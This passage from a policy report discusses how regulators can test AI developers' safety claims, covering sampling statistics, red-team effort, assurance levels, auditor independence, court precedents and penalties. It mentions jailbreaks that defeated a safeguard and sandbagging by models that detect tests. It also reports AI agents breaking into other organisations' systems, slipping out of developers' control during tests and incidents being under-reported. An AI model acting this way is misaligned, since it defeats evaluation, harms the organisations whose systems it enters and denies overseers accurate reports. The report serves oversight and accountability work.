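> We tested Model A4 for the ability to break into computer networks, with its safeguards off. We had decided that solving 10 of 20 tasks would count as dangerous. On 3 March the model solved 11. On 17 March, after we had rewritten four tasks that we considered unfair, it solved 8. Our own staff designed, ran and paid for both evaluations. The tasks are in the annex.

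Company A could call this "no dangerous capability" by counting only the second run. It may have been right to rewrite the tasks, and a gap of three tasks in 20 could be due to chance. The question has narrowed the dispute to four tasks that a specialist can examine, so the official doesn't have to guess.

### The burden on small firms and citizens

A large developer can answer a request for evidence from its files, but a firm with five employees may not have any, and neither does a parent worried about a chatbot. If a consultation looks like an audit, the firm and the parent may decide not to respond, and the companies that already dominate the submissions will dominate them even more.

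The worry is reasonable, though there is little direct evidence of how many people such questions deter. Time is a clearer barrier. ISED gave the public 30 days to respond, and Scassa argues that short deadlines favour those with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and people with full workloads. Some civil society groups boycotted the consultation and set up their own.

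The evidence a regulator asks for should depend on the claim. A company that says its safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests should show how it knows. A parent who describes what a chatbot told a child is already giving evidence, and needs only to say when it happened and which product was involved. The regulator can put two or three plain questions at the front of the consultation, keep the technical ones in a separate form for developers, and let a small firm answer "we have not tested this" without penalty.

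Small firms also need a way to be heard without writing a submission. Since 1996, US law has required the EPA and OSHA to hold panels with small business representatives before proposing rules that would heavily affect many small businesses. Critics argue that trade associations use these panels to speak for their larger members, so officials should invite small firms directly.

Some developers will respond to the technical form by making no factual claims. The regulator loses some information, but it can apply its published default assumption to those developers. Companies that want a better figure know what to send.

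## Testing the claims that matter

When Company A fills in the regulator's form, it reports its own tests. An official who needs better evidence must get someone else to test the model. The official has to decide which claims to test, who will test them, how much of the company the testers may see, and what a pass or a fail would prove.

### Which claims to test

A regulator can pay to test only a few of the assurances in a docket, and it should start with those that would change the rule if they were false. Company A's statement that it shares the regulator's commitment to safety would not affect the rule either way. Claim (b), the six-month delay, matters, but the regulator can check it easily by asking laboratories how long their tests took. Claims (a) and (c) are about the model itself, and if either is false, the public could face serious harm.

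*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check leading developers, gives a very uncertain estimate of roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for a light outside assessment of one AI system. Under the rule that a test is worth up to about 41% of the harm from a false claim, a $500,000 test is worth its cost if wrongly accepting claim (a) could do more than about $1.2 million of damage.

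The regulator also has to restate the claim so that a test could disprove it. "Our safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests" doesn't specify which version of the model is meant, who wrote the requests or whether a vague or partial answer counts as a failure. A safeguard that refused every request would stop 100% of the prohibited ones, so the assessor should also count the legitimate requests it blocks.

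Officials should also test a few of the less important claims, chosen at random. If companies can predict which claims the regulator will test, they have less reason to be careful with the others.

### What 299 tests can show

Suppose an assessor draws 299 prohibited requests at random from a large pool, and Company A's safeguard stops them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%, and it would be lower still if the failure rate were higher. The assessor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 1%. This requires at least 299 tests because the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 0.99 is 298.1.

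Requiring no failures in the 299 requests can fail firms with good safeguards. A safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time, as Company A's letter implies, would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even one that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 26% chance of failing the test. The assessor can make the test fairer, without relaxing the standard of proof, by running more requests and allowing a few failures.

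| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The assessor must set the number of tests and the permitted failures in advance. An assessor who keeps testing until the total looks good will eventually pass almost anyone. Company A reran its hacking evaluation after rewriting four tasks, which shows how easily a second attempt can replace the first.

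A random sample also has to be drawn from some pool of requests. Company A could supply prohibited requests from its usage logs, most of which would probably be clumsy, or specialists could write harder ones. The same safeguard might stop 99% of the logged requests and 85% of the specialists' requests, so the figure means little unless the report describes the pool.

### Why random tests do not bound an attacker

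Users can try again, so a safeguard with a low failure rate can still be likely to fail. If it fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the risk can be higher or lower than 63%. A user who sends an identical request 100 times may get 100 refusals. The company may also notice the attempts and close the account, so the assessor should check how many tries an attacker gets before anyone reacts. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and shares whatever works.

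Random tests estimate an average over many requests, but an attacker looks for the worst case. For example, Company A's safeguard might stop every request written in ordinary language but none written in one obscure code. If one request in 1,000 in the pool uses that code, the safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, and 299 random tests would miss the problem 74% of the time. An attacker who discovers the code would get through on every attempt. A larger random sample from this pool would not reveal that, because it would still be estimating the 0.1% average.

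The assessor therefore needs a separate test in which skilled people try to break the safeguard, and should report how much effort they needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used this measure to compare two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, in the newer model. The testers' effort is a better guide to an attacker's difficulty than a percentage, though other attackers may do better than the testers did. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours, the test shows only that those people, using their methods, needed more than 40 hours.

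### Why the firm should not choose the test

A company that knows the questions can tune its safeguard to them. In the earlier calculation, a borrowed list cut the likelihood ratio of a pass from 9 to 1.8. A company can also cheat without falsifying its test results. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had begun to discover this by testing the cars on the road.

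An AI developer could do the same by treating an assessor's account differently from a customer's. The model may also detect a test without the developer's involvement and perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors choose their own measures and criteria, and work in a secure environment where the company can't watch or influence the tests. Assessors could also repeat some of the tests, at little expense, through an ordinary customer account that the company doesn't know about.

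The company should still see the findings before publication, so that it can correct factual errors. It may know, for instance, that the assessor tested an outdated filter. The assessor should publish what changed as a result.

In an invented test of claim (a), the assessor writes 773 new requests and decides to allow three failures. The safeguard fails five times, or 0.65% of the time. Two specialists then spend 40 hours trying to break it, and after nine hours they find a wording that gets 18 of 20 prohibited requests through.

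Company A could fairly say that 0.65% is better than the 1% it claimed. The assessor could fairly reply that the company has not shown a rate below 1%, because five failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The regulator needs to settle this only if its rule would treat 1.4% differently from 1%. The nine-hour break matters much more, because it means that claim (a) describes casual users and gives very little information about people determined to cause harm.

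### Four levels of assurance

The tests above concern one safeguard on one model. An assessor who wants to vouch for more needs to see more of the company. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, based on what the assessor checked directly and what it took on the firm's word.

Claim (a) needs only limited assurance, the lowest level. Over a few weeks or months, the assessor sends requests to several versions of the model, reads their written reasoning, and switches filters on and off. It also sees a few internal documents about the system and interviews key staff. It largely trusts the company's account of everything else, including the model's training. The assessor can find a weak filter or an obvious dangerous capability but would probably miss deliberate concealment. This level was already feasible in January 2026, and assessors had run early pilots by then.

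Moderate assurance takes months at least and would suit claim (c). The assessor gets a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and decisions, and interviews across several departments. It reruns some of the company's evaluations, so it could discover that Company A had tested Model A4 twice in March and counted only the better result. It also checks that customers are getting the model it examined. But the assessor still assumes the parts it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $1 million or more and expected this level to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and assessors standardised their methods.

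At high assurance, several assessors work with the company for years. They have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and monitor training and deployment continuously. Someone other than the company pays them. Regulators still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the assessors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon, though they were uncertain.

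Very high assurance should work even when a company is trying hard to cheat. It uses methods from arms control verification, including unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware, and several independent teams. It should miss only cheating that relies on wholly new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. It was infeasible in January 2026, and the researchers hoped it would become feasible in late 2027 at the earliest. They estimated that either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

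The paper recommends limited assurance as the minimum for all leading AI systems and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would gain from more of it. The recommended minimum should therefore be examined with some care, but the levels are useful to a regulator whoever does the assessments.

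An accurate assessment can mislead officials who apply it too broadly. Company A's main product might pass while a large customer uses a version with fewer filters. The company might change a setting the week after the test, or connect a model that is safe in conversation to tools that let it act on other computers. It might also guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that a finding should state the conditions on which it depends and expire when those conditions change.

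### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An assessor with full access may still write whatever keeps the client happy. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. Plants used to choose their auditors and pay them directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

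The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system for two years and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

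Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so a regulator who relied on the audits would have missed nearly nine out of ten violators. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

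The researchers introduced all these changes together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. An AI regulator would also find the system harder to copy. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating the measurement, but two red teams may reasonably get different results from the same model. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign among hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model.

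Even with few assessors, the regulator could collect a levy from developers, pay assessors out of it, and hire a different team to repeat one test in ten. Random assignment could begin with simpler work that many more laboratories could run, such as the 773 requests in claim (a).

### Who controls testing now

None of the main arrangements for testing AI models resembles Gujarat's reformed system.

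| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR took no fee, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic, though METR may disclose that it did | Nobody |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fees from developers; officials should ask about the other three | OpenAI, which can also request delays | Nobody |
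| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK taxpayers | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Nobody |
| EU AI Office | The office, which can appoint outside experts | The EU budget | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The Commission, with fines |
| US voluntary framework | US government | US taxpayers | US government | Formally nobody, though export controls have had that effect |

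Anthropic's arrangement gives assessors the deepest access of the company-run schemes. In October 2026 it let six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists what the company expects of assessors, including expertise and no equity in the firm they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

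Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But American bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to financial auditors.

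METR's first report from inside Anthropic supports part of this criticism. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. From one benchmark index, they estimated 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. An official who quotes "twice as fast" should also quote the range.

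METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment examined how fast a company was progressing, which is information its competitors would also want.

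But METR disagreed with its host on some points. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It could compare the two versions only because it had read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

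In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four assessors reduces dependence on any one of them, but if their scopes don't overlap, none of them repeats another's work.

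The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers for access but not for money. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. This is probably the clearest public example of outside testing making a model safer. The testing worked because OpenAI gave the institute access and accepted its findings.

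The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

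AI testing in the United States is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Because the government can block a model, it hardly needs a formal right to test it. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information on the framework, so companies and the public cannot easily tell what standard models must meet.

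### What the Commons committee proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework. It treats this gap as separate from the institute's lack of a legal right of access to models and from the lack of any power to restrict or stop a release. The distinction is useful because an assessor may have access but be unable to publish, and a published finding may have no effect.

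The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". The GPT-5 case did not test this, because OpenAI fixed the flaws. If OpenAI had disagreed, the institute could have published its concerns but could not have stopped the release. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

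Even under a new law, the testers should arguably stay separate from the regulator. Engineers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine their employer, and the institute could lose that cooperation if it became an enforcer. A regulator could commission tests from the institute and take responsibility for any penalty itself.

The committee also noted that most developers of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. Independent verification of such a model therefore has to come before its release to be of much use.

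MPs have already met the limits of voluntary verification. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November in which the Prime Minister read out part of a letter from the institute. The letter said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that evidence showed this was accelerating development, and that how far it would go was highly uncertain. METR had just studied the same question at Anthropic, but Anthropic refused to give Byrne's committee the full report. In the refusal letter, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

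### A body to check the assessors

One idea under discussion is a standards body for the industry that would decide what counts as a competent assessment. Developers have already pledged, in what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge means little if a company can choose whichever auditor or evaluator is most lenient.

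Accounting shows what can go wrong when a profession supervises itself. American audit firms used to review one another's work. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron's misleading accounts. Later that year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and whose rules and budget the SEC approves. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the general failure rate because inspectors concentrate on riskier audits. Still, inspections seem to keep finding problems long after Enron's collapse.

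Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. An industry-run body could start sooner and would have more engineers, but it would let the companies under assessment define a pass, which is the same problem as letting Company A supply the test questions. A reasonable compromise is for developers to propose test methods and for a public body to approve them.

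### Secrets, security, delay and staff

Developers' trade-secret objection is weaker against a confidential filing with a regulator than against publication, since drug companies routinely give the FDA their manufacturing methods along with their trial data. US federal employees who unlawfully disclose a company's trade secrets commit a crime. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Confidential filing is harder when the regulator and the developer are in different countries. The US government, which has already asked American companies to hold models back from British testers, might also object to their sending trade secrets abroad.

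Security is a more serious concern, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack. Much of the testing doesn't need that access. For example, the assessor can send all 773 requests for claim (a) over an ordinary connection. For deeper testing, assessors can work on the company's premises or use monitored devices. Researchers have also tried secure hardware that hides the model from the assessor and the test from the company. Anthropic and the UK institute have taken part in these trials, but so far only with small systems not in commercial use.

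Company A says that outside testing would delay each release by six months. Limited assurance typically takes a few weeks to a few months, and some of that time can overlap with the company's own tests. The institute published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week. Moderate assurance does take months, which is a good reason not to require it for every release. A regulator could examine the company's general practices once a year, run shorter tests on each new model, and conduct a new review after a serious incident.

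The staff shortage is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, limited assurance for all 24 would cost between $7 million and $14 million, which large developers could easily afford. But the people who can do the work are scarce, and developers can pay them more. When METR moved in at Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

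A levy could pay for training and competitive salaries, and specialist subcontractors could serve several assessors. But for some years, regulators will have to leave many claims untested. They should not fill the gap with quick assessments by whoever is available, because Gujarat's old system produced an audit report for every plant and missed most of the violations. It is better to test claim (a) properly and treat the claims that nobody has tested as untested.

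## Writing the decision and holding firms to what they said

An outside assessor has tested claim (a), laboratories have answered the regulator's question about claim (b), and Company A has handed over its own results for claim (c), which nobody else has examined. The regulator still has to issue a final rule. How it writes up this evidence will affect whether the rule survives a court challenge and whether anyone can hold the company to what it said in its letter.

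### The record for Company A

The decision should include a short entry for each assurance the regulator relied on or rejected. Claim (b) needs two entries, one for the delay and one for safety.

| Claim | Evidence | Who checked it | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "our safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests" | 5 failures in 773 new requests; after nine hours, specialists found a wording that got 18 of 20 requests through | An outside assessor | High for casual users, almost none for determined attackers | The failure rate was 0.65%, but one wording defeated the safeguard |
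| (b) "outside testing would delay each release by six months" | None from the company; one laboratory takes seven weeks | The regulator, by asking laboratories | Low | The rule gives assessors 60 days, and some of that can overlap with the company's own tests |
| (b) testing would not improve safety | None from the company; the test of claim (a) exposed a serious flaw | The same assessor | None | The company can now fix a flaw it had not reported |
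| (c) "our own evaluations found no dangerous capability" | Model A4 solved 11 of 20 hacking tasks, then 8 after the company rewrote four | Nobody outside the company | None until someone examines the four tasks | The company had set 10 as dangerous, and the first score was higher |

A rule on everyday misuse could rely on Company A's 99% figure, which a sceptic might not expect. The regulator keeps the testing requirement because of the flaw the specialists found.

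The regulator may write "Nobody" in the third column but may not leave it blank. An official who wanted to drop the testing requirement because of claim (c) would also have to write "Nobody" there, and might reconsider. The entries take time, but a typical EPA air toxics rule raised only about 22 significant issues, and an assurance needs an entry only if the rule would be different without it.

The regulator can also turn an assurance into an obligation by making 99% a condition of releasing the model. Company A has little reason to object if it believes its own figure. If the company asks for 95% instead, the regulator learns how confident it is. Companies may quote lower figures next time, so this works best alongside a default assumption that gives them a reason to prove a high figure.

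### How such records fare in court

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts judge a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers cannot supply a missing reason after somebody sues.

An agency can lose in court if it dismisses industry's warnings without a proper answer. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in the voting papers they send out. Companies warned that boards would spend heavily on opposing those candidates. The SEC replied that directors might choose not to, but it neither estimated the cost nor explained why it could not. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down. Many regulators do not have the SEC's statutory duty to consider economic effects, and critics thought the court had asked too much. Still, an entry for claim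 (b) that read only "we disagree" would have the same weakness.

Accepting an assurance too easily is also risky. In 2016 the EPA gave a two-year conditional approval to new versions of the weedkiller dicamba, which their makers had designed to drift less than older ones. Farmers then reported widespread damage to neighbouring crops. The EPA renewed the approval in 2018, relying on stricter label instructions to prevent drift. In *National Family Farm Coalition v. EPA* (2020), the federal appeals court in San Francisco cancelled the renewal. The court found that the agency had treated the damage as alleged when its own files showed substantial damage, and had ignored evidence that even careful farmers could hardly follow the label. Like the approval of the 737 MAX, the renewal depended on an untested assumption about what people would do.

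British judges usually give ministers more discretion. In *R (British American Tobacco) v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), tobacco companies challenged plain cigarette packaging and submitted many expert reports arguing that it would not reduce smoking. The government gave these reports limited weight, and the High Court agreed. Much of the work had not been peer reviewed, ignored the wider research and did not use the companies' internal documents. An official could make the same criticisms of an AI developer's reports without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

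The same judge had ruled against the government a year earlier, in *R (British Academy of Songwriters, Composers and Authors) v Secretary of State for Business* (2015). Ministers had let people copy music they owned without compensating the rights holders, on the theory that sellers already charged for such copying in the price. EU law allowed this only if the harm to rights holders was minimal. The judge held that the government's evidence did not support the conclusion that it was, and he quashed the regulations.

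After *Prometheus*, a US agency is safer admitting that its evidence is thin than hiding the fact, even though a candid record gives opponents a list of weak points.

### Claims that nobody can test in time

A proper check of claim (c) would take months, and Company A wants to release Model A4 now. The regulator has to compare the harm that could happen in the meantime if the claim is false with what would be lost by delaying the release.

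Suppose the official thinks there is a 46% chance that claim (c) is false, and checking it would take four months. Releasing the model would do $100 million of harm a year if the claim is false, and keeping it off the market would cost $50 million a year if the claim is true. Over the four months, immediate release would cost about $15 million on average (0.46 × $100 million × 4/12) and waiting would cost $9 million (0.54 × $50 million × 4/12), so waiting is better. If close monitoring would prevent half the harm, the cost of release falls to under $8 million, and a provisional release is slightly better than waiting.

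This arithmetic assumes that harm builds up evenly and stops when the regulator acts. But a catastrophe could happen in the first week, and nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. In those cases the regulator should wait. Otherwise it can use any combination of four tools.

**Conditional approval** lets a company sell a product while it finishes gathering evidence. The FDA has approved some drugs this way since 1992, including Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry the remaining studies, and its users may resist losing it. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require the follow-up trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator could similarly require Company A to hire its assessor first.

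An expiry date on an approval means the company has to come back with evidence, but the regulator may not be ready to decide in time. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, and the European Commission extended it by a year because the scientific review was late. Automatic expiry gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, but delays by the regulator could then take a safe product off the market. Officials should publish a reason for each extension.

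Monitoring duties produce evidence about real use, but a company can report only what it notices. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that some of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in April 2026, and that the company discovered this only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Many trivial reports can also hide a serious one, so the duty needs a severity threshold.

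A trigger imposes an obligation automatically when a stated result appears, which spares the regulator a new rulemaking that could take years. But a company may avoid running the test that would set off the trigger, or rewrite the test's tasks. The bank supervisors' limit of five breaches also shows that a firm may behave worse after crossing a threshold. An outside assessor's result should therefore be enough to set off the trigger, and the obligations should increase if results get worse.

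For Model A4, the invented regulator could combine them like this:

> Company A may offer Model A4 through its own service but may not release the weights. Before launch, it must sign a contract with an outside assessor, who will examine the four rewritten tasks and repeat the evaluation by 31 May. Company A must report any use of the model to break into a network within 72 hours of discovering it. If the model solves 10 or more tasks in the assessor's evaluation, Company A must restrict the model's hacking abilities to approved security testers within 14 days. This approval lapses on 30 June unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

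### Penalties for false assurances

Several laws punish false statements by AI developers, but each leaves out a good deal of what companies write in consultations.

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US false statements offence (Title 18, section 1001) | Knowing and wilful falsehoods to the federal government on a point that matters | Five years in prison; usually $500,000 for a company | Honest mistakes, careless assumptions and most forecasts |
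| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | $1 million per violation | Costs, lesser harms, and reasonable statements made in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | False statements by large developers under the state's safety reporting regime | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Anything said before 2027 |
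| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's formal request | For general-purpose models, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Voluntary consultation replies |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The EU's lower tier of fines, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, covers misleading answers to national authorities.

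Company A's claim (a) was close to the truth on average, so a prosecutor would have a weak case against it. Claim (b) is a cost forecast, which is hard to prove false and falls outside SB 53. Claim (c) carries the most legal risk for the company, because the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold on 3 March. Company A would answer that it considered the first test unfair, and a court would have to decide whether leaving that test out was reasonable.

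These laws mostly don't cover the convenient assumptions that did so much damage in banking and aviation. The UK's Online Safety Act goes a little further by making it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom, the communications regulator, false information in answer to a formal demand. An AI regulator could ask for the same power.

The FTC alleged that in the early 1990s the oil company Unocal assured California's air regulator, which was writing fuel standards, that its research on cleaner petrol was not proprietary, while it was seeking patents on the results. The regulator's standards overlapped with the patents, and Unocal later demanded royalties. Unocal argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected its statements, but in 2004 the FTC's commissioners held that the right did not protect the deliberate deception alleged. Unocal agreed in 2005 to stop enforcing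 the patents, so there was no final ruling on whether it had misled the regulator.

### The 2026 investigation and lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Executives had signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The inquiry had begun in the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

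The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents. If so, the agency could compare the companies' statements to customers with their own logs. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation has produced no public finding against either company.

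The FTC can act against misleading AI claims under existing law. A company breaks the FTC Act if it misleads reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them, even unintentionally. It must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so Company A would need its test results before it advertised the 99% figure. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order first and seeks fines if the company breaks the order.

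Also on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence, and that OpenAI misled people into believing the product had been adequately tested for safety (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). Iowa's petition draws partly on earlier lawsuits by bereaved parents (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

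OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. The allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current product is any safer. Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging that they hid serious risks and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

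California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that its agents slipped out of its control during tests more than 80 times, though it had told the public about only 27 incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

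OpenAI has admitted the break-in at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Whether OpenAI deceived anyone is still in dispute, and no court has decided the question in any of the ten states' cases. The two incident counts, 80 and 27, might use different definitions of an incident, though the gap between them looks bad. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

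California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would be trivial if a court counted only incidents, but it could be very large if the court counted misleading messages. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

### Whether liability makes firms say less

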